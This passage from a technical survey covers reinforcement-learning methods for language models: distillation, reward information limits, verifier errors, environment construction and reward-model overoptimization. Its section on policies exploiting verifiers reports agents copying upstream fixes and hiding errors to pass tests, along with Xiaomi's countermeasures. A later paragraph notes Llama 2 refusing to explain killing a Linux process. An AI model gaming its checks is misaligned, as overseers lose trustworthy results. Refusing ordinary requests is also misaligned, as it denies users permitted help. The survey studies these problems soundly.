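- **Overlap with a hidden reference.** The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's. To judge this exactly, the reward model would have to know the hidden human summary, which would also make writing a perfect answer trivial. Online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while another pass of offline DPO raised it to 0.358.

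Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither rules out other explanations. When answers have only two words, a fixed dataset probably covers more of what a policy might write. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have learned too little to be useful. An earlier Google DeepMind study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), also found that data coverage and quality could not convincingly explain the gap. Its offline policies were better than its online ones at telling which of two answers was preferred but worse at writing answers, and the study emphasises the role of on-policy sampling itself.

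The information puzzle does not arise in verifiable-reward training, because running a test suite on a program sampled from the policy can produce information that no existing dataset contains. If checking takes little compute, the case for online training is therefore stronger with a verifier than with a reward model.

### Regression, filtering and evolution strategies

Several other methods use fresh samples but avoid the usual policy-gradient formula. REBEL, from Gao and colleagues, uses the same algebra as DPO with the previous iteration's policy, π_t, as the reference. It has access to numerical rewards, so it fits their difference by regression:

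$$L = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\right)^2.$$

Here η controls how far the policy moves in each iteration. At the first gradient step both log-ratios are zero, and the update is proportional to

$$\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big].$$

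If the current policy wrote both answers, this is exactly RLOO with two answers per prompt. The methods differ only in later steps on the same batch, where REBEL's update shrinks as the policy approaches its target. With η = 1 and a reward difference of 1, the updates stop once the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of e. This limits how far the policy moves on one batch, much as clipping does. Gao and colleagues also show that the natural policy gradient, which limits each step by how much the policy's output changes, is an approximate form of REBEL. On summarisation with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, REBEL outperformed PPO, DPO, REINFORCE and RLOO.

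Filtering methods such as RAFT (Reward-Ranked Fine-Tuning) sample several answers, keep the best and train the model to imitate them. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the trainer keeps every correct answer, the first imitation step follows Σ r ∇log π, which is REINFORCE without a baseline. Keeping only the best answer to each prompt changes the weighting, because a prompt with one success counts as much as a prompt with many. In either case, wrong answers affect training only by being left out of the data. Carrino and colleagues found that discarding below-average answers could make training collapse in a small model. Filtering is still useful for preparing supervised data, as in the middle stages of DeepSeek-R1's training.

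Evolution strategies don't compute gradients of token probabilities at all. The trainer adds random noise ε to the model's parameters, measures the reward J of each altered model, and moves the parameters towards the alterations that did well:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[J(\theta+s\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[J(\theta+s\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big],$$

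where ε follows a standard normal distribution and s sets the amount of noise. This formula comes from the same log-derivative identity as REINFORCE, but the random choice is over parameters instead of tokens. The trainer only has to run the model, which saves the memory that backpropagation would need. However, each score has to guide a change to billions of parameters, without the information that backpropagation gives about how each one affects the sampled tokens.

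### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation also trains on the model's own rollouts, but replaces the single reward with a comparison at every token. The model being trained, the student, writes an answer. A teacher model then reads it and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, write the loss as

$$L_{\mathrm{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

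In on-policy distillation, the teacher responds to text the student wrote, including its mistakes, so the student can learn how to continue after making one. Ordinary distillation trains the student on the teacher's answers, which never show it how to do this.

Distillation is closely related to the objective behind DPO. Suppose the teacher is the exact optimum for some reward r and reference model. Substituting the formula for π* into the loss gives

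$$L_{\mathrm{OPD}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big) + \text{constant}.$$

The student then maximises the same KL-penalised reward that was used to train the teacher, but without evaluating it. Real teachers do not maximise this reward exactly, so the student also learns their errors.

Trainers usually hold the sampled text fixed when they differentiate this loss. The update at each position is then a policy gradient in which every possible token has an immediate reward of log(π_teacher/π_θ). Suppose the student gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "but" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The rewards are −1.10 for "so" and +0.69 for "but". A full-vocabulary version averages over all tokens exactly, so "but" contributes to the update even if the student doesn't sample it. The update ignores how a token affects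 later ones, except to the extent that the teacher's probabilities already reflect this.

This signal is much denser than GRPO's. A 10,000-token answer provides 10,000 comparisons, and the student can still learn from a prompt when every answer in the group fails. But the student still has to generate rollouts, and its loss is lowest when it exactly matches the teacher. According to Cui and colleagues, distillation can also become unstable if the student is too weak to approximate the teacher.

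*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a pipeline of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, and finally full-vocabulary on-policy distillation from more than 40 teachers. The best teacher for a subject may come from a different stage of the model's development or have a different architecture. The earlier V4 recipe used specialists trained with GRPO as teachers. In such a pipeline, policy-gradient training produces better behaviour and distillation combines it in one model. A developer with access to a stronger model can use distillation instead of reinforcement learning, but needs another source of improvement to surpass every available teacher.

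### Self-distillation

Self-distillation tries to avoid this dependence by using the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as a worked solution, while the student's contains only the problem. Cui and colleagues describe the underlying assumption as "evaluation is easier than generation", which is close to the generation-verification gap. They put the GPU memory saving at 40% to 60% compared with using a separate teacher.

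A teacher that has seen the solution may also be a poor guide to solving the problem without it. Cui and colleagues cite work in which such teachers discouraged the student from expressing uncertainty, improving results on familiar problems but worsening them on unfamiliar ones. Their overview also includes AntiSD, which trains the student on mathematics to move away from the informed teacher. If moving toward the teacher and moving away from it can both help, the difference between teacher and student is not a reliable reward by itself.

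Many newer methods therefore combine self-distillation with rewards. SRPO, for example, uses reinforcement learning for successful rollouts and self-distillation for failed ones. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAL, which adds hindsight to GRPO for multi-turn tasks. After a rollout, a frozen copy of the policy recomputes the probability of each token in each response, with the result of that action added to the prompt. The update then raises the probability of tokens that became more likely and lowers it for those that became less likely.

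TRIAL gives more weight to turns where hindsight changes the probabilities more. If three turns of equal length have average changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. These weights measure how much the model would revise its response, which may differ from how much the response affected the final reward. TRIAL leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged and limits the added loss to keep it small relative to GRPO's.

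With Qwen3-1.7B, TRIAL completed 75.2% of WebShop tasks, compared with 56.4% for GRPO alone. It also beat a version that weighted all turns equally on both WebShop and ALFWorld. The gains are large but limited to small models and two simple environments. They came from adding a token-level signal to a policy gradient whose overall direction still came from the task's reward.

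## Whether reward and verification are the bottleneck

TRIAL, like nearly every method described so far, needs a correct score for each finished rollout. With more compute, developers can generate more rollouts, but for many tasks they still can't get a score they can trust. If this is the main constraint, progress depends more on the supply of tasks with reliable verifiers than on the update rule. A learned simulator would not remove this constraint, because the simulated rollouts would still need scores.

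The claim that reward and verification are the bottleneck combines two problems. A pass-or-fail score carries little information, so the policy learns little from each rollout. The verifier may also be wrong or not exist. More rollouts can make up for the first problem but not for a verifier that consistently accepts wrong answers, and longer training against such a verifier may make the policy worse.

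### How much a pass-or-fail score can teach

In the essay *bits per sample*, Dwarkesh Patel measures the signal in bits. If the policy passes a task with probability p, one pass-or-fail result conveys at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The average information from a pass/fail reward peaks at one bit per rollout, when the pass rate p is 0.5. At a pass rate of 1%, a success conveys 6.64 bits and a failure conveys 0.0145 bits. Because successes are so rare, the average is only 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits per rollout.

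Low pass rates also produce many groups with identical rewards, from which GRPO learns nothing. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance that 16 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^16, or about 85%.

| Pass rate | Most information per rollout (bits) | Groups of 16 with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 85% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 19% |
| 50% | 1.00 | Less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 19% |
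| 99% | 0.08 | 85% |

At 1%, the trainer needs about 107 rollouts on average to get one group with a gradient. At 0.1%, it needs about 1,000.

Pretraining provides far more information per token than reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the limit for pretraining at 16 bits per token early on and a few bits per token once it is well under way. A 10,000-token rollout with a pass-or-fail reward provides at most 0.0001 bits per token.

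Yet reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model within ten updates. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation, which its author calls speculative. Most of the bits in pretraining concern details that don't affect whether the model succeeds at a given task, while every bit of a task's reward concerns success. If a pretrained model already knows 1,000 ways to approach a type of problem, picking the best one takes only about 10 bits, while learning English from scratch would take vastly more. The number of bits in the rewards therefore limits how much new knowledge they can add, but it doesn't rule out large gains for a model that already has the necessary skills.

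### Keeping tasks at a useful difficulty

A curriculum can get more information from each rollout by choosing tasks that the current policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails. DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces groups with identical rewards, but only after the trainer has generated their rollouts. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid most of that waste in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*. Their method, Pilot-Commit, allows up to 64 rollouts per problem. It runs 16 first, then runs the other 48 only if the policy passed between 12.5% and 75% of the first 16. The range extends further below 50% than above it because problems tend to become easier during training.

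On mathematics, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy. DAPO needed 2.3 to 4.0 times as many, and in one setting never reached that accuracy. With only 16 rollouts per problem, GRPO needed just 1.0 to 1.4 times as many as Pilot-Commit, probably because eight pilot attempts give a poor estimate of the pass rate and use up half the budget.

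*VCRL* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) selects problems by the variance of their rewards. For most of training, it keeps only problems with 5 to 11 correct answers out of 16, and it fills the gaps in each batch with stored problems that met the variance threshold earlier. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 57.8% with this selection, 50.3% with GRPO and 53.1% with GSPO after the same number of updates.

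In agent tasks, every rollout in a group often fails. In *Where to Start, How to Move*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on tool-use tasks with groups of 16. Under GRPO, every rollout failed in 43% of groups early in training and in 23% at the end. The untrained model solved 38% of the test tasks. If every task had that pass rate, fewer than one group in 1,000 would fail completely. But the model solved each test task in either all three attempts or none. Few tasks can therefore be at a useful difficulty even when the average pass rate is moderate.

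The proposed remedy is to replay the opening steps of a successful solution and let the policy finish the task. With the best version, the share of groups without a success fell from 33% to 12% during training, and the final model solved 60.7% of test tasks unaided, compared with 52.0% for GRPO. Replacing failed groups, as DAPO does, helped the 8-billion-parameter model (58.7%) but hurt the 4-billion-parameter model (42.0%, compared with 54.3% for GRPO). All the methods used the same number of rollouts. The replay method needs a successful solution for every task, so it relies on demonstrations to make rewards more frequent.

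### Verifiers and their errors

Selecting tasks of medium difficulty makes scores more informative but not more accurate. A simple calculation shows when errors matter. If a verifier wrongly accepts a fraction a of bad answers and wrongly rejects a fraction b of good ones, the measured pass rate is

$$m = p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

If a verifier's errors are random, its false acceptance rate a and false rejection rate b don't depend on the policy, so the gradient of the expected measured reward m is the true gradient multiplied by 1 − a − b. With 5% false acceptance and 15% false rejection, the gradient points in the same direction but is a fifth shorter. A larger batch can compensate for the extra noise, which is worst on hard tasks. If the policy solves 1% of problems and the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers, about two thirds of the rewarded answers are wrong. But most verifier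 errors are not random. A verifier tends to accept the same kinds of wrong answer every time, so the policy can learn to produce them.

An answer matcher checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as a success. On yes-or-no questions, a model that knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 55%, and more than four fifths of its successes are guesses. When preparing data for Pilot-Commit, Kim and colleagues removed yes-or-no questions from one training set to make it harder. A matcher can also reject a correct answer because it is in an unexpected form or lacks the required box. Jiang and colleagues used 17,000 problems that all have integer answers, which makes differences in form less likely.

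Unit tests accept wrong programs when they don't cover all the required behaviour, and reject valid ones when they check for details the task description never mentioned. Some tests also give different results on different runs. When Xiaomi's engineers built the coding tasks for *MiMo-V2.6*, they ran the tests with and without the reference solution and required the same results in eight reruns. This catches very unreliable tests, but a suite that fails at random on 5% of runs would still pass all eight about 66% of the time.

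The engineers also had a coding agent attempt each task four times. An auditing agent then judged the solutions against the task description and compared its judgements with the test results. Disagreements marked tasks for further review. This procedure can find errors that nobody would notice by reading the tests, although the auditing agent can also make mistakes.

Security tasks show how much the design of a verifier matters. In one type of task, the agent must write an input that triggers a particular bug in a program. A common verifier accepts any input that crashes the faulty version but not the repaired one. This verifier rejects correct inputs if the repair was incomplete, and unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the result. Xiaomi's engineers instead require the crash report to show the same type of error at the same place in the code as the original bug report.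 This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time. The engineers rejected a language-model judge because its verdicts on the same input varied between runs.

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to an exact verifier. Its main weakness, as with AlphaProof, is that the formal statement may not match the original problem.

Developers often use a language model to score reports, spreadsheets and other professional work against a rubric. *MiMo-V2.6* describes rubrics made of separate yes-or-no items. Code checks items with a definite answer, such as a value in a database, and a model judges the rest. Xiaomi's engineers looked for ambiguous items by comparing repeated judgements and judgements from different models. Judges can agree and still share the same error, so the engineers also tested the rubrics on solutions that looked correct but were produced without doing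 the work.

### Policies that exploit their verifiers

A policy can learn to exploit an error in the reward even if it rarely does so at first. Suppose honest attempts at a task pass 30% of the time and a shortcut always passes, but the policy takes the shortcut only once in 100 attempts. The mean reward is 0.307. The average advantage is +0.693 for shortcuts and −0.007 for honest attempts, so training makes the shortcut more common. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy takes the shortcut every time.

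*MiMo-V2.6* gives examples from software repair, where the agent receives an old version of a project and a description of a bug. One agent installed a newer release of pytest, a Python testing tool, and read its source code to find the fix for a bug. Others downloaded a repaired file from the Astropy project, copied the latest version of Matplotlib, or looked up the change history of a Django bug report. The tests may be correct in such cases, because the copied code does fix the bug. But the reward doesn't measure the ability to work out the repair, which is what the developers wanted to train.

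Xiaomi's engineers removed leftover build files and later project history from the tasks, and cut off access to outside code. A "hack agent" then searched for remaining shortcuts and found many that had never appeared in training. The engineers repeated the search and repairs until it found no more. During training, a grading agent also set the reward to zero for rollouts confirmed to use a shortcut. These stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the run, not counting any the grader missed. With about 25,000 rollouts per update, even 1% would mean about 250 rewarded shortcuts per update if nobody corrected them.

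Policies can also pass tests with poor code. Xiaomi's engineers compared two coding runs of the smaller MiMo-V2.6 model, with and without the grading agent. Audits found that policies trained without the grader increasingly hid errors, relaxed input checks and added speculative code that might pass more tests. Their rollouts also lengthened rapidly, and gains in the pass rate became hard to sustain. With the grader, the pass rate kept improving through the 52nd update, and patches tended to be smaller and more precise.

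The grader shifts advantage towards the better passing solutions. In a group with two passes and two failures, each pass starts with an advantage of 0.5. If the grader gives the passes quality factors of 1 and 0.5, their advantages become 0.67 and 0.33. Their total stays the same, as do the advantages of the failures. For some tasks that the policy usually passes, the engineers instead multiply the test result by scores for the quality of the solution and of the agent's working method, so a group in which every rollout passes can still produce a gradient.

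Grading took 12.7% of the reinforcement-learning budget for the larger model, or about $330,000 of $2.6 million. More compute can therefore improve grading to some extent. But the model being trained can exploit a model that grades it, much as it can over-optimise against a reward model.

### Building tasks and environments

In October 2026, Xiaomi released about 7,000 training tasks and their verifiers with *MiMo-V2.6*. It also released a 9-billion-parameter model that it had fine-tuned on data generated by MiMo and then trained separately in each domain with GRPO. The table gives that model's scores on Xiaomi's own test sets, which have the same task distribution as the training sets.

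| Domain | Training tasks | Verifier | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3,000 | Executable tests | 51.6 | 59.9 |
| Reproducing security bugs | 1,000 | Rules | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| Knowledge work | 1,000 | Model judging against a rubric | 62.2 | 70.6 |
| Web development | 2,000 | Visual grading | 64.0 | 72.4 |

The model also improved on public benchmarks, by 5.1 points on SWE-bench Verified (software repair), 5.3 on OfficeQA Pro (questions about office documents) and 15.7 on Terminal Bench 2.1. So a few thousand well-made tasks can produce clear gains in a small model. But the earlier fine-tuning often helped more, raising the software score from 19.5 to 51.6 and the knowledge-work score from 28.5 to 62.2.

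Much of the work is making environments realistic but easy to reset. For the knowledge-work tasks, Xiaomi's agents built local imitations of business software and filled them with files and database records. They had to keep names, dates and totals consistent so that a task could require information from several sources. These imitations are ordinary programs with fixed behaviour, unlike neural simulators, which predict what a tool would return.

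Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, get more training out of existing environments by adding a layer of software around them. The layer can change an environment in three ways:

- A Stage changes the starting state. In a household task that asks for a clean mug on a desk, it might hide the mug in a drawer or wash it in advance.
- A Contract changes the permitted actions or what the agent observes, for example by cutting the description of a room to two sentences.
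- A Chain joins two tasks into one, and the agent succeeds only if both original verifiers accept the result.

A language model studies the policy's successes and failures, writes changes aimed at its weaknesses, and tests them with new rollouts. It revises or discards changes that make the task impossible or too easy. The original verifier stays in place, so the developers get new tasks without writing and checking new verifiers. The old verifiers' errors also remain, and a Chain can compound them. If each of two verifiers wrongly rejects 5% of good results, the pair rejects almost 10%.

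Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on either the original or the altered environments. The altered ones modestly raised success on familiar types of ALFWorld task, from 81.4% to 87.9%, and in the WebShop simulation, from 66.0% to 67.4%. On unfamiliar types of ALFWorld task, success fell from 89.6% to 88.8%.

In a larger experiment, agents learned written advice from up to 300 software environments and applied it to new problems, without any reinforcement learning. Their success rate rose from 47.7% to 54.8% with altered environments, to 52.1% with original ones and to 50.4% with newly generated ones. Tasks that suit the learner may therefore help more than a larger number of generic tasks, although the result may not carry over to training with GRPO.

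### Evidence that compute still limits results

If reward were always the main constraint, extra compute would add little once the tasks and verifier were fixed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested this over more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a fixed set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They describe the pass rate on held-out problems after an amount of compute C as

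$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for the final recipe, ScaleRL, training reaches 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times.

A curve fitted to the pass rate over the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's run closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000. The pass rate kept rising with the same problems and the same checker, so neither had yet become the limit. The ceiling on the pass rate also depended on things other than reward. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and larger batches and longer answers also raised it. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter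 model using one sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Some improvements in ScaleRL come from using rewards better. The recipe excludes groups with identical rewards from the loss and permanently drops any problem that the policy has passed at least 90% of the time. In separate tests, both changes raised the performance ceiling.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied how to divide a fixed total of rollouts, which is the product of problems per batch, rollouts per problem and number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, a million rollouts allow about 4,000 updates at 8 rollouts per problem, but only about 60 at 512. In experiments that used about 120,000 GPU-hours, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the total and then levelled off. It levelled off at 512 on problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time. It was lower on problems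 that the model solved at most 6% of the time, because sampling very many rollouts per problem used too much of the total on problems that gave little or no signal.

Cheng and colleagues treat the compute for generating answers as the main constraint in single-turn training, but their results show that the number of problems can also limit performance. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 rollouts per problem, but with 500 it stopped improving at 256, and more rollouts led to overfitting. Extra compute is therefore most useful when the developer also has enough suitable problems.

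Most developers may stop training well before performance reaches a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that performance usually plateaus at far more compute than limited-compute runs use. At the scale of those runs, a simpler formula in which performance rises with the logarithm of compute fits about as well as one with a plateau. Both formulas reliably predicted mathematics results at up to twice the compute they were fitted on, but their predictions for coding and planning were less reliable.

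Whether compute or verification is the tighter constraint depends on the domain. In mathematics with known answers, it is usually compute, until the policy has mastered most of the available problems or can't solve the rest at all. In software engineering, both matter. The larger MiMo-V2.6 model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 as Xiaomi spent its $2.6 million, but that spending followed extensive work on tests and shortcuts. In knowledge work and visual design, the quality of the judge limits how far a developer can safely optimize the score.

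Xiaomi's engineers found it too difficult to verify results reliably during training for long game-development projects, scientific research and robot control. They extended the model to such areas by distilling it from teacher models, and trained the teachers on synthetic demonstrations where they could not design reliable rewards. In some machine-learning experiments, by contrast, a program can read the final error rate instantly, but producing it may take hours of GPU time.

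## Whether a reward model is a learned model of the environment

When no program can score an answer, as in most conversation, RLHF updates the policy using scores that a reward model predicts. This was the basis for the objection to the label "model-free" in the LessWrong exchange described earlier. If the objection is right, developers have been training language models against a learned part of the environment since InstructGPT, and their problems with reward models may show what to expect from learned simulators.

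### The case for counting it

In the usual textbook definition, a model of an environment is whatever an agent needs to simulate the next state and reward that follow an action. In single-turn text, the trainer already knows the next state, so it only has to learn the reward. RLHF therefore trains the policy in an environment with exact transitions and predicted rewards. In the bandit view there are no transitions, so a learned reward function covers everything that follows the action.

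The procedure also resembles Dyna. The trainer collects real experience (people's comparisons), fits a model to it, and trains the policy on outcomes that the model predicts. Without the model, a person would have to judge every rollout. At one minute per judgement, a single update of 25,000 rollouts, the size Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2.6, would take about 420 hours. Like a simulator of a four-hour experiment, a reward model is useful because it saves the time needed to collect real experience.

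Sherry Yang's definition of a world model includes the reward as one of three learned parts:

$$\mathcal{W} = (\hat{T}, \hat{R}, \hat{G}).$$

T̂ predicts the next state, R̂ predicts the reward, and Ĝ estimates the distribution of real tasks. To train a policy, one draws a task from Ĝ, uses T̂ to predict the result of each action, and scores that result with R̂. For a robot, Ĝ would produce scenes and instructions, T̂ would predict the video that follows the robot's movements, and R̂ would predict whether the robot succeeded. An RLHF trainer has an exact rule in place of T̂ and normally draws prompts from a dataset, so only R̂ is learned. By this definition, a reward model is one component of a world model.

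### The case against

Researchers who build simulators for language agents often leave the reward out of their definitions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a policy as a map from states to actions and a world model as a map from states and actions to subsequent states. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) defines a language world model by the prediction

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid d, h_t, a_t),$$

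where d is a description of the environment, h_t the history so far, a_t the agent's action and ô the predicted reply. The simulator adds the reply to the history, the agent acts again, and the two can continue like this for many turns. A reward model returns only a number, which gives the agent nothing to respond to.

A reward model doesn't predict how the user will respond, which matters in a conversation but not when the episode ends with the answer. Suppose a user wants help with a tax form, and the assistant can either guess the user's country or ask. A reward model can score both messages, but it doesn't predict the user's reply or the better answer that the reply would make possible, and the value of asking depends on both.

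People who compare the two messages may already consider how the conversation is likely to continue. Their judgement is then closer to a value than to an immediate reward, and a network trained on it partly serves as a critic. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) cites several lines of work arguing that reward models should represent advantages, because this fits how people give feedback. But an estimate of how well a conversation will go can't produce the user's next message.

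The two sides are mostly describing different tasks. For single-turn text, the reward is the only unknown part of the environment's response, and the reward model estimates it, so it seems fair to call RLHF partly model-based. For conversations and tool use, a simulator would also have to predict the user's replies or the tools' outputs, which a reward model does not do.

### Environment, agent and joint models

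Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, argue for asking which relationship a world model captures before asking which variables it predicts. An environment model predicts future observations for any sequence of actions, while an agent model predicts future actions for any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts actions and observations together as they unfold, with nobody choosing the actions from outside.

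Their framework concerns observations, so a reward model fits into it only if a person's judgement counts as an observation. The following classification assumes that it does.

| Network | Input | Prediction | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The conversation so far | The assistant's next message | Agent |
| Pretrained language model | Any text so far | The next words, whoever wrote them | Joint |
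| Simulator of a tool or user | The history and the latest action | The reply | Environment |
| Reward model | A prompt and an answer | A judgement of the answer | Environment, for one final observation |

This helps assess the suggestion that pretraining already makes all reinforcement learning of language models model-based. A pretrained model has learned how people usually reply to the things others usually say, but it may not have learned how they would reply to something nobody says.

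Baltieri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hidden coin. One action tosses the coin again and the other leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets a noisy reading of which side is up. If each reading is wrong 10% of the time, one reading of heads makes heads 90% likely, two make it 98.8% likely and three 99.9%. An agent could leave the coin alone any number of times, so a full environment model needs infinitely many states to represent every possible belief. But if the agent always tosses again after at most two such turns, a joint model needs only five states. An environment model restricted to what this agent does needs the same five, plus one that marks any other action as outside its range.

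A model learned from rollouts can therefore be small and accurate while covering only the actions that the policy took. The restricted model in the example returns a failure symbol for any other action. Reward models have a similar limit, because they are trained on people's comparisons of answers that some earlier policy wrote. But a neural reward model has no failure symbol, so it returns an ordinary score however strange the answer is.

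### Objective mismatch

A learned model can also fail because its developers trained it for one purpose and use it for another, which researchers in model-based reinforcement learning call objective mismatch. They usually train a dynamics model to predict the next state, but use it to produce a policy that earns a high reward. Suppose a warehouse robot spends 99% of its time on open floor and 1% on a ramp. A model that is almost perfect on the floor but badly wrong on the ramp may have a lower average error than one that is slightly worse on the floor but right on the ramp, yet the second model may produce a much better policy.

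Lambert and Calandra argue that RLHF has a more complicated version of the problem, with three objectives that aren't linked. Developers train the reward model to match people's comparisons, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and then evaluate the result with benchmarks or users' opinions. In practice, reward models matched at most 60% to 75% of held-out comparisons, yet developers commonly assumed that a policy was improving as long as its reward was rising.

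Lambert and Calandra's examples include the Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. They suggest that the reward model scored cautious phrases too highly. In his later book, Lambert says that the choice of training data and deployment settings such as the system prompt also contributed to such cases.

RLHF differs from model-based reinforcement learning in that developers have no true reward to measure. A robotics researcher can run the policy and compare its true reward with the learned model's prediction, but RLHF developers can only collect more human opinions or use another proxy. DPO doesn't solve this problem. It trains the reward and the policy as one network, which removes the gap between those two, but developers still have to choose the right comparisons and evaluations.

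### How far a policy can follow a learned score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimised against a learned score before true quality falls. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

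They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. The alternative was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

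The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of d² = 6.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt.

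| Answers per prompt, n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Increasing the number of answers from 100 to 1,400 improves the result only slightly, and increasing it to 60,000 makes the result worse than it was at 100. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

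The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the location of this peak is very sensitive to the quality of the reward model. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79. In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

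Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected gold score of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold score of 3. The expected gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

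Model-based reinforcement learning has the same problem when a policy finds situations that a dynamics model predicts too favourably. But this similarity is weak evidence that a reward model is an environment model, because other imperfect objectives fail in the same way. Policies also exploit faulty test suites, which are not learned. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. In that study, GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score.

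### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the KL divergence from the initial policy is at most K, and the trainer has M comparisons, the average gain in true reward is at most

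$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the fraction of all answers that would suit a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log m) above the average, so even perfect use of the comparisons can't do much better than that.

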